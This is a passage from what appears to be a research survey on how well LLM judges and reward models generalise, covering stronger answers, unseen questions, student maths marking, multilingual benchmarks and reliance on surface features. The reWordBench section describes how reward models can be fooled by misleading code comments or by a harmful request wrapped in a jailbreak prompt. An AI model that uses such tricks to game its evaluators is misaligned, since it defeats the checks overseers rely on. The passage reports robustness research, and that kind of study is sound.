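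When a retrained judge replaces an old one, performance on old material drops little, if at all. Backward compatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points on DeepScaleR and was close to zero or slightly positive on MMLU-Pro.

Singh and colleagues also tried giving a judge trained on weak answers some extra training on strong ones, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch. They report that this improved future-proofing for all three models, but accuracy on strong answers rose for only two of them, by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 points for Mistral-Small-24B. Ministral-8B's future-proofing improved only because the judge got worse at weak answers, which narrowed the gap between its two scores.

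### New questions

Trained judges did worse on unseen questions in all but one of the 18 DeepScaleR comparisons, by 4.9 points on average. The untrained models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by less than two points, so the unseen questions were not much harder. The drop is likely because a maths problem has one right answer. A judge that saw a problem several times in training may memorise the answer and look for it in new solutions, which doesn't help with unseen problems.

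The largest loss was 10.2 points, for Mistral-Small-24B trained with both methods on strong answers. It scored 81.3% on seen questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. Before training, it had scored about 38% on each. Training raised the scores by 44 and 33 points, so about three quarters of the gain carried over to unseen questions. Supervised fine-tuning alone usually led to smaller losses, but those judges had also gained much less from training. All of the unseen questions came from the same collections as the seen ones, so the study doesn't show whether a judge trained on olympiad problems could assess an essay.

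### What a simulated timeline can show

The weak and strong models stand in for older and newer ones, but strength and age don't match exactly. Ministral-8B, one of the weak models, came out a month after Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the strong ones. Some of the strong models are also much larger. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when answers improve than of what happens as time passes.

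Its results are also hard to extrapolate to newer models. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and models from late 2026 solve far harder problems. The test includes only questions that both weak and strong models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong, which excludes the hardest ones. The estimated benefit of retraining is probably too high, because each retrained judge had learned from the same strong models whose answers it then assessed, while a developer who retrains a judge today will use it on models that do not exist yet.

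### When users want different things

In most tasks, unlike in maths problems, the better answer depends on who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow different preferences for the same task.

Zhou and Li began with prompts from existing benchmarks for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each answer, designed to make that answer the best choice. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", the model matched a terse, formal answer with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual answer with a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of each new prompt. The benchmark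 has 1,097 instances, each with four answers and 12 prompts.

In this design, each answer is the right choice for a quarter of the prompts in its set. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the answers in the same order would therefore do no better than chance, scoring exactly 50% on pairs and 25% at picking the best of four.

The best of 24 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70% on pairs, so it clearly takes the request into account, but it picked the best of four answers only 49% of the time. If its errors on the three comparisons in each set of four were independent, that second score would be even lower, at 0.7³ ≈ 34%, so its errors must cluster in the same sets. A bias towards one style would have this effect, since the reward model would get every comparison right when the user wants that style and several wrong when the user doesn't. Language models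 trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models through the probabilities they give to answers, scored only about 55% on pairs.

The preferences in RMGAP come from the language models that wrote the prompts, although Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the instances by hand. The prompts also state or strongly imply what the user wants. Real users often leave this out, which would make the task harder.

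### Marking students' mathematics

Judges are mostly trained and tested on answers written by other models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, none trained as a judge, on 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students. The answers cover 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. For comparison, language models told to act as students wrote another 224 answers to the same problems. The same experts marked both sets. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the experts' mark and how often it was wrong by two marks or more.

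| Judge | Exact, model-written | Exact, students | Two or more off, model-written | Two or more off, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' answers. Unclear marking rules can't explain this, because a second human marker gave the same mark as the first on 82% of 50 sampled student answers and was never two marks off.

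Mao and colleagues suggest that students make less predictable mistakes. When the researchers gave a language model the beginning of a faulty solution, it predicted the next step less well if a student had written it. Changing the surface style of the answers did not eliminate this difference. The difference in marks could still come partly from the mix of answers, since entirely right or entirely wrong solutions are easier to mark than those that deserve partial credit.

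Gemini 3 Pro's large marking errors were mostly disagreements with the experts about how much a fault matters. The researchers examined the 64 student answers on which it was at least two marks off. In 41% of them, the dispute was about how severely to punish a mistake, and the judge often gave credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation. Another 31% involved gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition, which the judge treated more leniently than the experts did. The rest were about presentation and skipped steps.

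### Judging research ideas

A research idea has no reference solution, and its value may not be clear for years. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three substitutes for a correct answer: whether a conference accepted the resulting paper, how often other papers cited it, and which idea two experts preferred. A language model reduced each paper to a short proposal that left out the results. In a check of 200 cases, people who read only the proposals agreed with the paper-based label 84.5% of the time, which is a rough estimate of the best score a judge could reach.

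The study includes three systems built on Llama-3.1-8B, with different training. The scores are accuracy on pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

| System | Accepted or rejected | More or less cited | Human or machine idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted as a judge | 49.3% | 50.3% | 45% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on general preferences | 50.4% | 47.3% | 21% |
| IdeaReward, trained on 19,670 pairs of ideas | 67.3% | 70.3% | 100% |

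General preference training did not help with the first two tests, and it made results on the third much worse. In that test, experts chose between an idea by a person and one by a language model. All eight general reward models scored below 50%, some as low as 8%, so they strongly preferred machine-written ideas. Training on pairs of ideas helped in all three tests, and the trained model also beat much larger judges without this training. The best of those judges, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 62.8% on accepted and rejected papers, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.0%.

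The perfect score in the last column may be misleading. IdeaReward's training data also included pairs of human-written and machine-written ideas, so it may have learned to recognise human writing. The acceptance and citation tests are more reliable evidence, because people wrote all the papers being compared.

A judge trained to recognise one sign of a good idea can do poorly on others. SciJudge, an earlier model trained to predict which paper gets more citations, scored 60.6% on citations, the highest of the existing systems. It scored 51.6% on conference decisions and 20% on comparing human-written with machine-written ideas.

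Xin and colleagues also had their model choose the best of seven ideas on each of 60 topics. Excluding ties, experts preferred its choice to a general reward model's 82% of the time and to GPT-5.5's 63% of the time, though the lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

### Choosing between AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time. The other models all scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. The estimated figure for human experts is 77%.

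These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 92 pairs. The margin of error around 60% is about ten points either way, and probably wider because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The labels are also uncertain. Before any discussion, the ten researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore had them discuss their disagreements, two at a time, and revise their scores. They kept only the pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that people can form a considered opinion in this sort of set-up.

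Some of the models' errors came from using the wrong criterion. Each proposal answers a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. The judges were told not to focus on how well the proposal answers that question, but the models often did. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, or about three pairs, on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Examples of the researchers' judgements helped only some models. The models often used these examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

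### Missing knowledge or missing judgement?

A judge may fail on a new task because it lacks subject knowledge, or because it has that knowledge but evaluates the answers badly. More subject knowledge would fix the first problem, but training on critiques or preference pairs from the new task would work better for the second.

RealMath-Eval suggests poor weighing, because the judges had the solution and the marking scheme and still gave credit where the experts did not. The idea experiments are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 18 to 20 points on conference decisions and citations after training on fewer than 20,000 pairs, so it may already have known enough and needed to learn what reviewers value. But the pairs also contain information about the field, such as which topics are popular, so the model may have gained knowledge too. In TASTE, even the human experts' disagreements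 had both causes. Baig and colleagues attribute 9% of them to one researcher not knowing earlier work, 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

Giving judges the missing knowledge would help to separate the two causes. Suppose a judge trained on mathematics scores 60% on legal questions and a judge trained on law, starting from the same model, scores 80%. A researcher then gives both of them a reference answer to every question:

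| Judge | No reference | With reference, if knowledge was missing | With reference, if judgement was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics | 60% | 81% | 64% |
| Trained on law | 80% | 83% | 83% |

If the gap nearly closes, the maths judge could already compare answers and lacked only legal knowledge. If the gap remains, the judge can't use that knowledge even when it is available. Mao and colleagues ran only the version with references, so their results can't show how much the references helped.

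Singh and colleagues' data would allow another version of this test. Mistral-Small-24B could solve fewer than half of the maths problems, and training on critiques raised its score as a judge from 38% to as much as 71% on unseen questions. Some of that gain may come from mathematics it learned from GPT-4o's critiques, and some from a reduction in position bias, which consistent accuracy penalises heavily. A second model trained only on GPT-4o's solutions to the same problems would learn the mathematics without practising comparing answers. The difference between the two models' scores as judges would show how much that practice helped.

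## How can a test separate judgement from reliance on surface features?

A judge that simply favours longer answers can still do well on new questions, because the better answers there are often longer too. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that the preferred answer is the longer one in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets.

Researchers have tried to separate quality from length and other surface features by rewording answers, by giving right and wrong answers the same range of styles, by changing one attribute at a time, and by looking for cases on which reward models disagree. These tests need only scores or verdicts, so they also work on scalar reward models, which don't write critiques that could be compared with human reasons.

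### Changing the wording but not the ranking

RewardBench's maths pairs contain a formatting clue. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always puts it under an "Answer" heading. A program that looked for the box would get every pair right without doing any maths. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models use this clue by swapping the two layouts. One of the problems asks for an angle of a triangle:

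| Version | Right solution ends with | Wrong solution ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76°, in a box | 90°, under an "Answer" heading |
| Swapped | 76°, under an "Answer" heading | 90°, in a box |

The swap cut the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B-reward stayed at about 94%. Some high scores on these pairs therefore came partly from the layout. RewardBench is still used despite the flaw, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes its scores as close to saturation.

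The swap is one of 28 transformations in reWordBench. Some add meaningless text or put spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors, and the rest target maths, code or safety. All the transformations change the question or the answers, whereas some other tests reword the judge's instructions. They should never change which answer is better, even if they make both answers worse.

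Wu and colleagues tested ten of the leading reward models of December 2024. The table gives some of the largest drops in accuracy, with paraphrasing for comparison.

| Change | Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment "bad" on each line of the correct program and "good" on each line of the faulty one | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| Wrap a harmful request in a prompt designed to defeat safety training | Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B | 91% | 8% |
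| Add the other program after each program, where it never runs | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% | 15% |
| Shift every letter of the question two places in the alphabet | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
| Paraphrase the question and answers | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 75% |

A reward model that chose at random would score about 50%, so a score of 10% means that the model nearly always followed the misleading comments. The result for shifted letters is harder to interpret, because a reward model may be unable to decode the question. Even so, a score of 19% suggests that GRM-Llama3-8B then relied on some feature of the answers that tended to make it choose the worse one.

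Some of the transformations may also change which answer is better. A correct program with "bad" on every line still works, but a reviewer could reasonably object to it. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the machine-written paraphrases by hand, so some may have changed the meaning.

Accuracy can also stay the same when verdicts change. If a change turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong ones right, the 20 changes cancel out. Accuracy can even rise without indicating good judgement. Adding phrases such as "and true is true" raised the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1-8B from 71% to 83%.

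### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase the answers in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers, and trained with the loss

loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − paraphrase's score)²

Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, and the reward model scores it 3.8 and its paraphrase 3.0. The loss term for the error against the rating is 0.2² = 0.04, and the term for the gap between the two scores is 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, so training mostly pushes the two scores together.

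The table compares this reward model with one trained on the same ratings without paraphrases. The transformed scores cover all the changes that apply to each section of RewardBench.

| Section | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | With paraphrases, original | With paraphrases, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
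| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the drop shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. About half of that reduction came from higher accuracy on transformed pairs, and the rest from lower accuracy on the original ones. On Safety, the new reward model was less accurate on both original and transformed pairs, so its smaller drop was not a benefit.

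Training also helped with changes that were not in the training data. On Chat Hard, the average drop from changes other than paraphrasing shrank from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. Training seems to have made the reward model less sensitive to irrelevant changes in general, but not much better at recognising paraphrases of difficult answers.

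The new reward model also chose somewhat better answers in best-of-64 sampling. Its choices beat the standard reward model's in up to 59% of cases when Llama 3 70B was the judge, but Llama 3 70B was not independent because it had also generated the training paraphrases.

### Giving right and wrong answers the same styles

Rewording answers can't expose a preference for length, because the longer answer usually stays longer. RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), addresses this by presenting every right and wrong answer in the same three styles. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong. In the chat section, the researchers had it insert factual errors into its own correct answers. In maths and code, they sampled several solutions and kept one right and one wrong. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) to make a plain version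 of each answer, and summarised that version to make a short one.

Each of the 1,327 prompts has three right answers and three wrong ones, which make nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Liu and colleagues call a pair Easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, Normal if the styles match, and Hard if the wrong answer is more elaborate.

Suppose a reward model gives 1.5 points for being correct, 1 point for detail and 1 more for Markdown. The table shows the right answer's lead in each pair:

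| | Wrong, short | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, short** | +1.5 (Normal) | +0.5 (Hard) | −0.5 (Hard) |
| **Right, detailed** | +2.5 (Easy) | +1.5 (Normal) | +0.5 (Hard) |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | +3.5 (Easy) | +2.5 (Easy) | +1.5 (Normal) |

This reward model gets eight of the nine pairs right, for an average of 89%, yet it always prefers a well-formatted wrong answer to a short right one. This failure lowers its Hard score to 67%, but its full extent is visible only in the top-right cell.

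Real scores have risen steeply since 2024. The newer scores below come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose best model still had the highest average in the comparison Wang and colleagues published in September 2026.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested in 2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
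| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| The same, with a larger training set of 40 million pairs (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The 2024 Skywork model had the highest average in the original study, but when the wrong answer was more elaborate, it chose that answer more than half the time. SOLAR, a language model trained with DPO, had the opposite bias and did best when the right answer was plainer. The strongest 2025 models do well on all three splits, so a preference for length or Markdown can't explain much of their success.

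### A high Hard score can be misleading

A reward model can do well on Hard pairs just by preferring short answers. Wang and colleagues showed this by retraining a 9-billion-parameter reward model with training pairs weighted only by length, so that pairs with a longer preferred answer counted for less, or in reverse. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 46.3%. On Normal pairs, where neither answer has a style advantage, it fell from 70.0% to 66.7%. Retraining had replaced one bias with another and made the model slightly worse at finding errors.

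Their main method, patterning, is more selective. It estimates how each training pair affects the loss on each part of RM-Bench, then gives more weight to pairs that should help on Hard and less to pairs that should help on Easy. Averaged over five runs, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal accuracy barely changed. The model relied less on style but did not get better at detecting errors. The researchers also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the gain is weaker evidence than the same gain on an unused test.

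Patterning had a side effect on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Easy accuracy on these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. In these pairs the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal, so the right answer is longer because it answers the question, whereas length is a surface feature in a question about history. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs of the same kind. When they restored the normal weight of those pairs, accuracy recovered to 83.0%.

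RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a reward model swayed by a confident tone could still do well. The benchmark also assumes that correctness outweighs everything else. In the chat section, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the formatted incorrect answers average 489. Some readers might find a detailed answer with an error more useful than a single correct sentence, but they would first need to know where the error was.

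### Changing one quality at a time

Researchers can easily vary styles because they can name them in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), presents CROME, a training method meant to work without a list of surface features. It starts from the qualities that ought to matter and assumes that an answer's true value depends only on these and the question. The pairs of answers it trains on could also serve as a test.

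A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them, changing as little else as possible. For the earlier question about the Moon landing, it might change the answer "1969" to "1968". The original and edited answers form a new preference pair, and the label depends on whether the edit made the answer better or worse.

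Srivastava and colleagues also create pairs in which neither answer should win. They attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie, rather than editing length or formatting. For example, if the question is how long to boil an egg, "1969" and a friendly, bulleted passage about Neil Armstrong are equally useless. Training pushes the predicted preference towards 50%, so the reward model is penalised for favouring the bulleted passage.

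CROME trains on the original data plus the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Its reported gains in average accuracy on RewardBench are up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on Safety and 7.2% on Reasoning. It also did better than other training methods on reWordBench, which is more useful evidence here because it tests a different kind of change.

A reward model could satisfy the tied pairs by learning to recognise irrelevant answers and give them all the same low score, while still favouring bullets in relevant answers. The gains on reWordBench suggest that the model learned more than this. Preventing this shortcut would take tied pairs of relevant answers that differ only in surface features, which requires a list of those features, and CROME is designed to avoid needing one.

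The edits are imperfect too. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and what counts as quality depends on the model that makes the edits. If that model wrongly dates the first Moon landing to 1968, it will label the wrong answer as better. In tests for other languages, edits that change cultural details may likewise alter more than the researchers intended.

### Searching a benchmark for shortcuts

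Surface features can raise a reward model's score only if they predict the benchmark's labels. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such features. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "contains a numbered list". It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for each example. Statistical tests then find the patterns associated with a particular label, and the researchers keep only those that show the same association in a separate part of the data.

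This search found surface patterns in RewardBench 2 that predict the labels. If the longer answer is better in 65% of a test's pairs, a reward model that scores 70% is 20 points above chance but only five points above a rule that always picks the longer answer.

A reward model does not necessarily use a pattern that appears in the data. UNMASK has a further stage that tests whether a model relies on a pattern. A language model rewrites an example to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the tested model's prediction changes. They ran this stage on models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. BERT, an early language model, relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. On a sentiment task, they found no pattern that the models relied on.

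Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search on RewardBench 2, so their results show which shortcuts are available, not which ones reward models use. A pattern that predicts the labels may also be legitimate. For example, the wording of a refusal will predict the label when a request is dangerous, because refusing is often the better answer.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

All of these tests start from questions or features that somebody chose. The Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition, by Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), lets disagreements between reward models choose the cases. It works as follows:

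1. Take 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks and have a language model rewrite them, so that memorised answers are less useful. Collect five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models.
2. Score every answer with ten reward models, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For every two reward models, select the ten pairs of answers on which they differ most.
4. Ask a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which answer is better. A reward model earns a win if it prefers the same one.
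5. Rank the reward models from their wins with the Bradley–Terry formula.

For reward models A and B, the difference on a pair of answers is

discrepancy = |A's lead for answer 1 − B's lead for answer 1|

where the lead is the score of answer 1 minus the score of answer 2. If A gives the answers 0.9 and 0.3 and B gives them 0.4 and 0.8, the leads are +0.6 and −0.4, and the discrepancy is 1.0. At least one of the two reward models must then be wrong, unless the answers are equally good. Ten cases for each of the 45 pairings make 450 in total, so the reference judge has little work to do however large the pool is.

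This order is almost the reverse of the order on RM-Bench. The table combines Luo and colleagues' results with published RM-Bench averages. The winner's RM-Bench average comes from *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Reward model | Rank out of 10 | Agreement with the reference judge | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 67.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 70.0% |
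| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 81.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 92.8% |

The models also rank in a substantially different order than they do on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well models such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B handle unfamiliar cases.

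But the reference judge could also explain the reversal. If Claude Sonnet 4 favours longer or better-formatted answers, it will judge against reward models that have learned not to favour them, which are the ones that do best on RM-Bench. Repeating the competition with answers of matched length and formatting, or asking people to judge the 450 cases, would be more informative than using another language model as the reference, since that model may have the same bias.

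The agreement rates are also a poor measure of overall accuracy. When two reward models prefer different answers, one wins and the other loses, so the average rate must be close to 50% however good the models are. The ten rates do average 50%. A reward model with an agreement rate of 24.9% therefore usually lost its sharpest disagreements with the other nine models, but it could still be right on most ordinary pairs.

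### Which flaws would each test miss?

The tests miss different flaws. The table shows four imaginary reward models, each with one flaw. The third column is for edits that leave length and tone unchanged.

| Flaw | Rewording | Same styles for right and wrong answers | Edits to one quality | Cases of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | Misses it, because the longer answer stays longer | Finds it: near 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard | Finds it, because the verdict doesn't follow the edit | Finds it, unless the reference judge also favours length |
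| Judges content well, but lets a confident tone override it | Misses it if the tone survives | Misses it, because tone doesn't vary | Misses it, because both answers have the same tone | Finds it if a rival lacks the bias |
| Has memorised public benchmarks | Finds it | Misses it if the test is public | Finds it if the edits are new | Finds it, because the prompts are new |
| Shares a false belief with other models | Misses it | Finds it if the test covers that fact | Misses it if the editing model shares the belief | Misses it, because no rival disagrees |

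Combining the methods would close some of these gaps. For example, if an automated search found that a confident tone predicts the labels, researchers could then write every right and wrong answer in both a confident and a hesitant tone. They would still miss any factual error shared by the reward models, the editing model and the reference judge. To find it, they would need labels from subject experts or a check against the facts.

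## How well do preference benchmarks cover languages other than English?

Preference benchmarks cover the major languages of Europe and Asia fairly well, but much of their text is translated from English. Recent judges score only about one to three points lower on translated questions than on the English originals. They do much worse in languages with less training data, such as Swahili and Telugu. On questions about a particular culture, many reward models respond more to surface cues than to content.

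### Translating RewardBench

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench into 23 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. It left out prompts that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and some programming tasks that translated badly, leaving 2,869 preference pairs per language. The pairs are the same in every language, so researchers can compare scores between languages directly.

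The benchmark also has 800 pairs of human-rated translations between English and either German or Chinese, which test whether a reward model can choose the better translation. GPT-4o chose correctly in 87–98% of pairs where one translation was the best available and the other the worst, and in 61–80% of pairs closer in quality.

Every reward model tested in 2024 did worse on the translated pairs than on the English ones. Language models prompted as judges scored 3 points lower on average. Scalar reward models and models trained with DPO dropped by more than 8 points, and the worst of them by more than 13. Tülu 2.5 13B, a scalar reward model, scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, while GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

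The ten best models lost about 6 points on each of Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, but only 2.3 on Reasoning. Code and formulas barely change in translation, which probably explains much of the difference. The boxed answers that reveal the right solution in RewardBench's maths pairs probably remain after translation too, so a reward model could use that clue in any language.

### The gap since 2024

In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges, including their own mR3, on both benchmarks. They trained mR3 on examples in 72 languages.

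| Judge | English | Average of 23 languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, not trained as a judge | 89.7% | 88.5% | 1.3 |
| RM-R1-32B | 90.9% | 88.0% | 2.9 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6% | 89.0% | 0.6 |
| mR3-14B | 90.8% | 89.2% | 1.6 |

Scalar reward models have improved as well. The best one in the 2024 study averaged 76.2% over the 23 languages. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was built on a multilingual model but trained only on English preference data. The general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 90.8%.

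The gap has probably narrowed partly because newer starting models handle more languages. But the English scores are also close to the benchmark's maximum, which limits the differences it can show between judges or languages.

A model can also have similar average accuracy in two languages but choose differently between the same pair of answers. Gureja and colleagues measured how often each model preferred the same answer in English and in translation. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B across the 23 languages, but its preferences changed more from one language to another.

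### What translation keeps and what it distorts

A translated benchmark keeps the original's questions and standards. An Indonesian version of RewardBench therefore tests whether a judge can apply RewardBench's standards in Indonesian, but Indonesian users may ask for different things and prefer different answers.

Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between pairs of translated answers. Their choices matched the original labels for 80.0% of pairs in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian. After the team refined the data, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

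The higher figures are not an independent check of the labels. Most disagreements were over safety questions where a native speaker had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as mistakes, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the section was meant to test. That is reasonable for a test of one safety policy, but it means the labels in those cases reflect the policy rather than the speakers' first preferences.

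Translation errors can also make a label wrong. If a translation drops the word "not" from the better answer, that answer may become false but still be labelled as better. The benchmark then penalises any judge that correctly prefers the other answer. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker translation system, scores fell by 1–3 points. Some of the gap between English and other languages may therefore come from poor translations rather than poor judging.

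### MM-Eval and the languages M-RewardBench leaves out

MM-Eval (Son et al., 2024) is a text benchmark in 18 languages. Its name is short for "Multilingual Meta-Evaluation", not "multimodal". It includes language-specific tests, such as questions about linguistics, that translation from another language can't produce. For example, an English question about rhyme has no useful Spanish translation, but a Spanish speaker could write a new one about Spanish words.

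The questions are not parallel across languages, so a lower score in one language may mean that the judge is weaker in that language or that the questions are harder.

M-RewardBench and MM-Eval can rank the same models differently. In tests by Anugraha and colleagues, Nemotron-Multilingual-49B beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on M-RewardBench, 89.0% to 86.6%, but lost to it on MM-Eval, 76.3% to 82.0%. A model that does well on M-RewardBench's translated chat, safety and reasoning questions may therefore not do well on MM-Eval's mix of languages and tasks.

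MM-Eval also covers some languages with much less training data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, give the following scores:

| Judge | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained as a judge | 86.2% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| mR3-8B | 88.8% | 77.5% | 75.8% |

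M-RewardBench includes neither Swahili nor Telugu, so its average doesn't reflect these drops. Scores are also hard to compare across papers. GPT-4o averages 81.1% on M-RewardBench in the original study and 85.8% in the one by Zhang and colleagues, a difference larger than most of the current gaps between languages.

### Do judges prefer text that sounds translated?

Translationese is the slightly unnatural style of many translations, with stiff wording or sentence patterns carried over from the original language. If a judge prefers it, a policy trained on that judge's verdicts will sound translated too.

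Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing human-written texts with machine versions produced by back-translation (translating a text into another language and back). Paired texts differed in length by at most 5%. The texts came from Belebele (reading comprehension), Aya (open-ended instructions) and XL-Sum (news summaries), and covered up to ten languages in each of three groups based on how much data exists for them (high-, mid- and low-resource). Some of the "human" texts were themselves careful translations, which weakens the contrast between human and machine text.

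The judge saw each pair in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted:

bias severity = consistent verdicts for the machine version / all consistent verdicts

If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and picks the machine version in 40 of those, its bias severity is 40/160 = 25%. In one setting, both versions were correct and differed only in style, so a judge with no preference would score about 50%. In the other, the machine version also contained an error, so a perfect judge would score 0%.

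GPT-4o's bias severity was low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones. Zhang and colleagues found that judges tended to choose the machine version when its activations were closer to those for English, and when it was easier for a model to predict from an English translation. These correlations don't prove that either property caused the choice.

The detailed results, which cover the setting with errors, also have a simpler explanation: the judge may barely understand some of the languages. On Aya, the untrained model chose the faulty version in 4.5% of consistent verdicts in English and 47.2% in Yoruba. A judge that barely understood Yoruba would guess, and so choose the faulty version about half the time, even if it had no preference for translated text. In two of the paper's three printed examples, the faulty version is the human text with a few words changed,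 not a back-translation, so a judge that picks it has missed an error but hasn't shown a preference for translationese. Putting the same error into both a human-written text and its back-translation would show whether judges accept it more often in the translated style.

#### Separating style from quality

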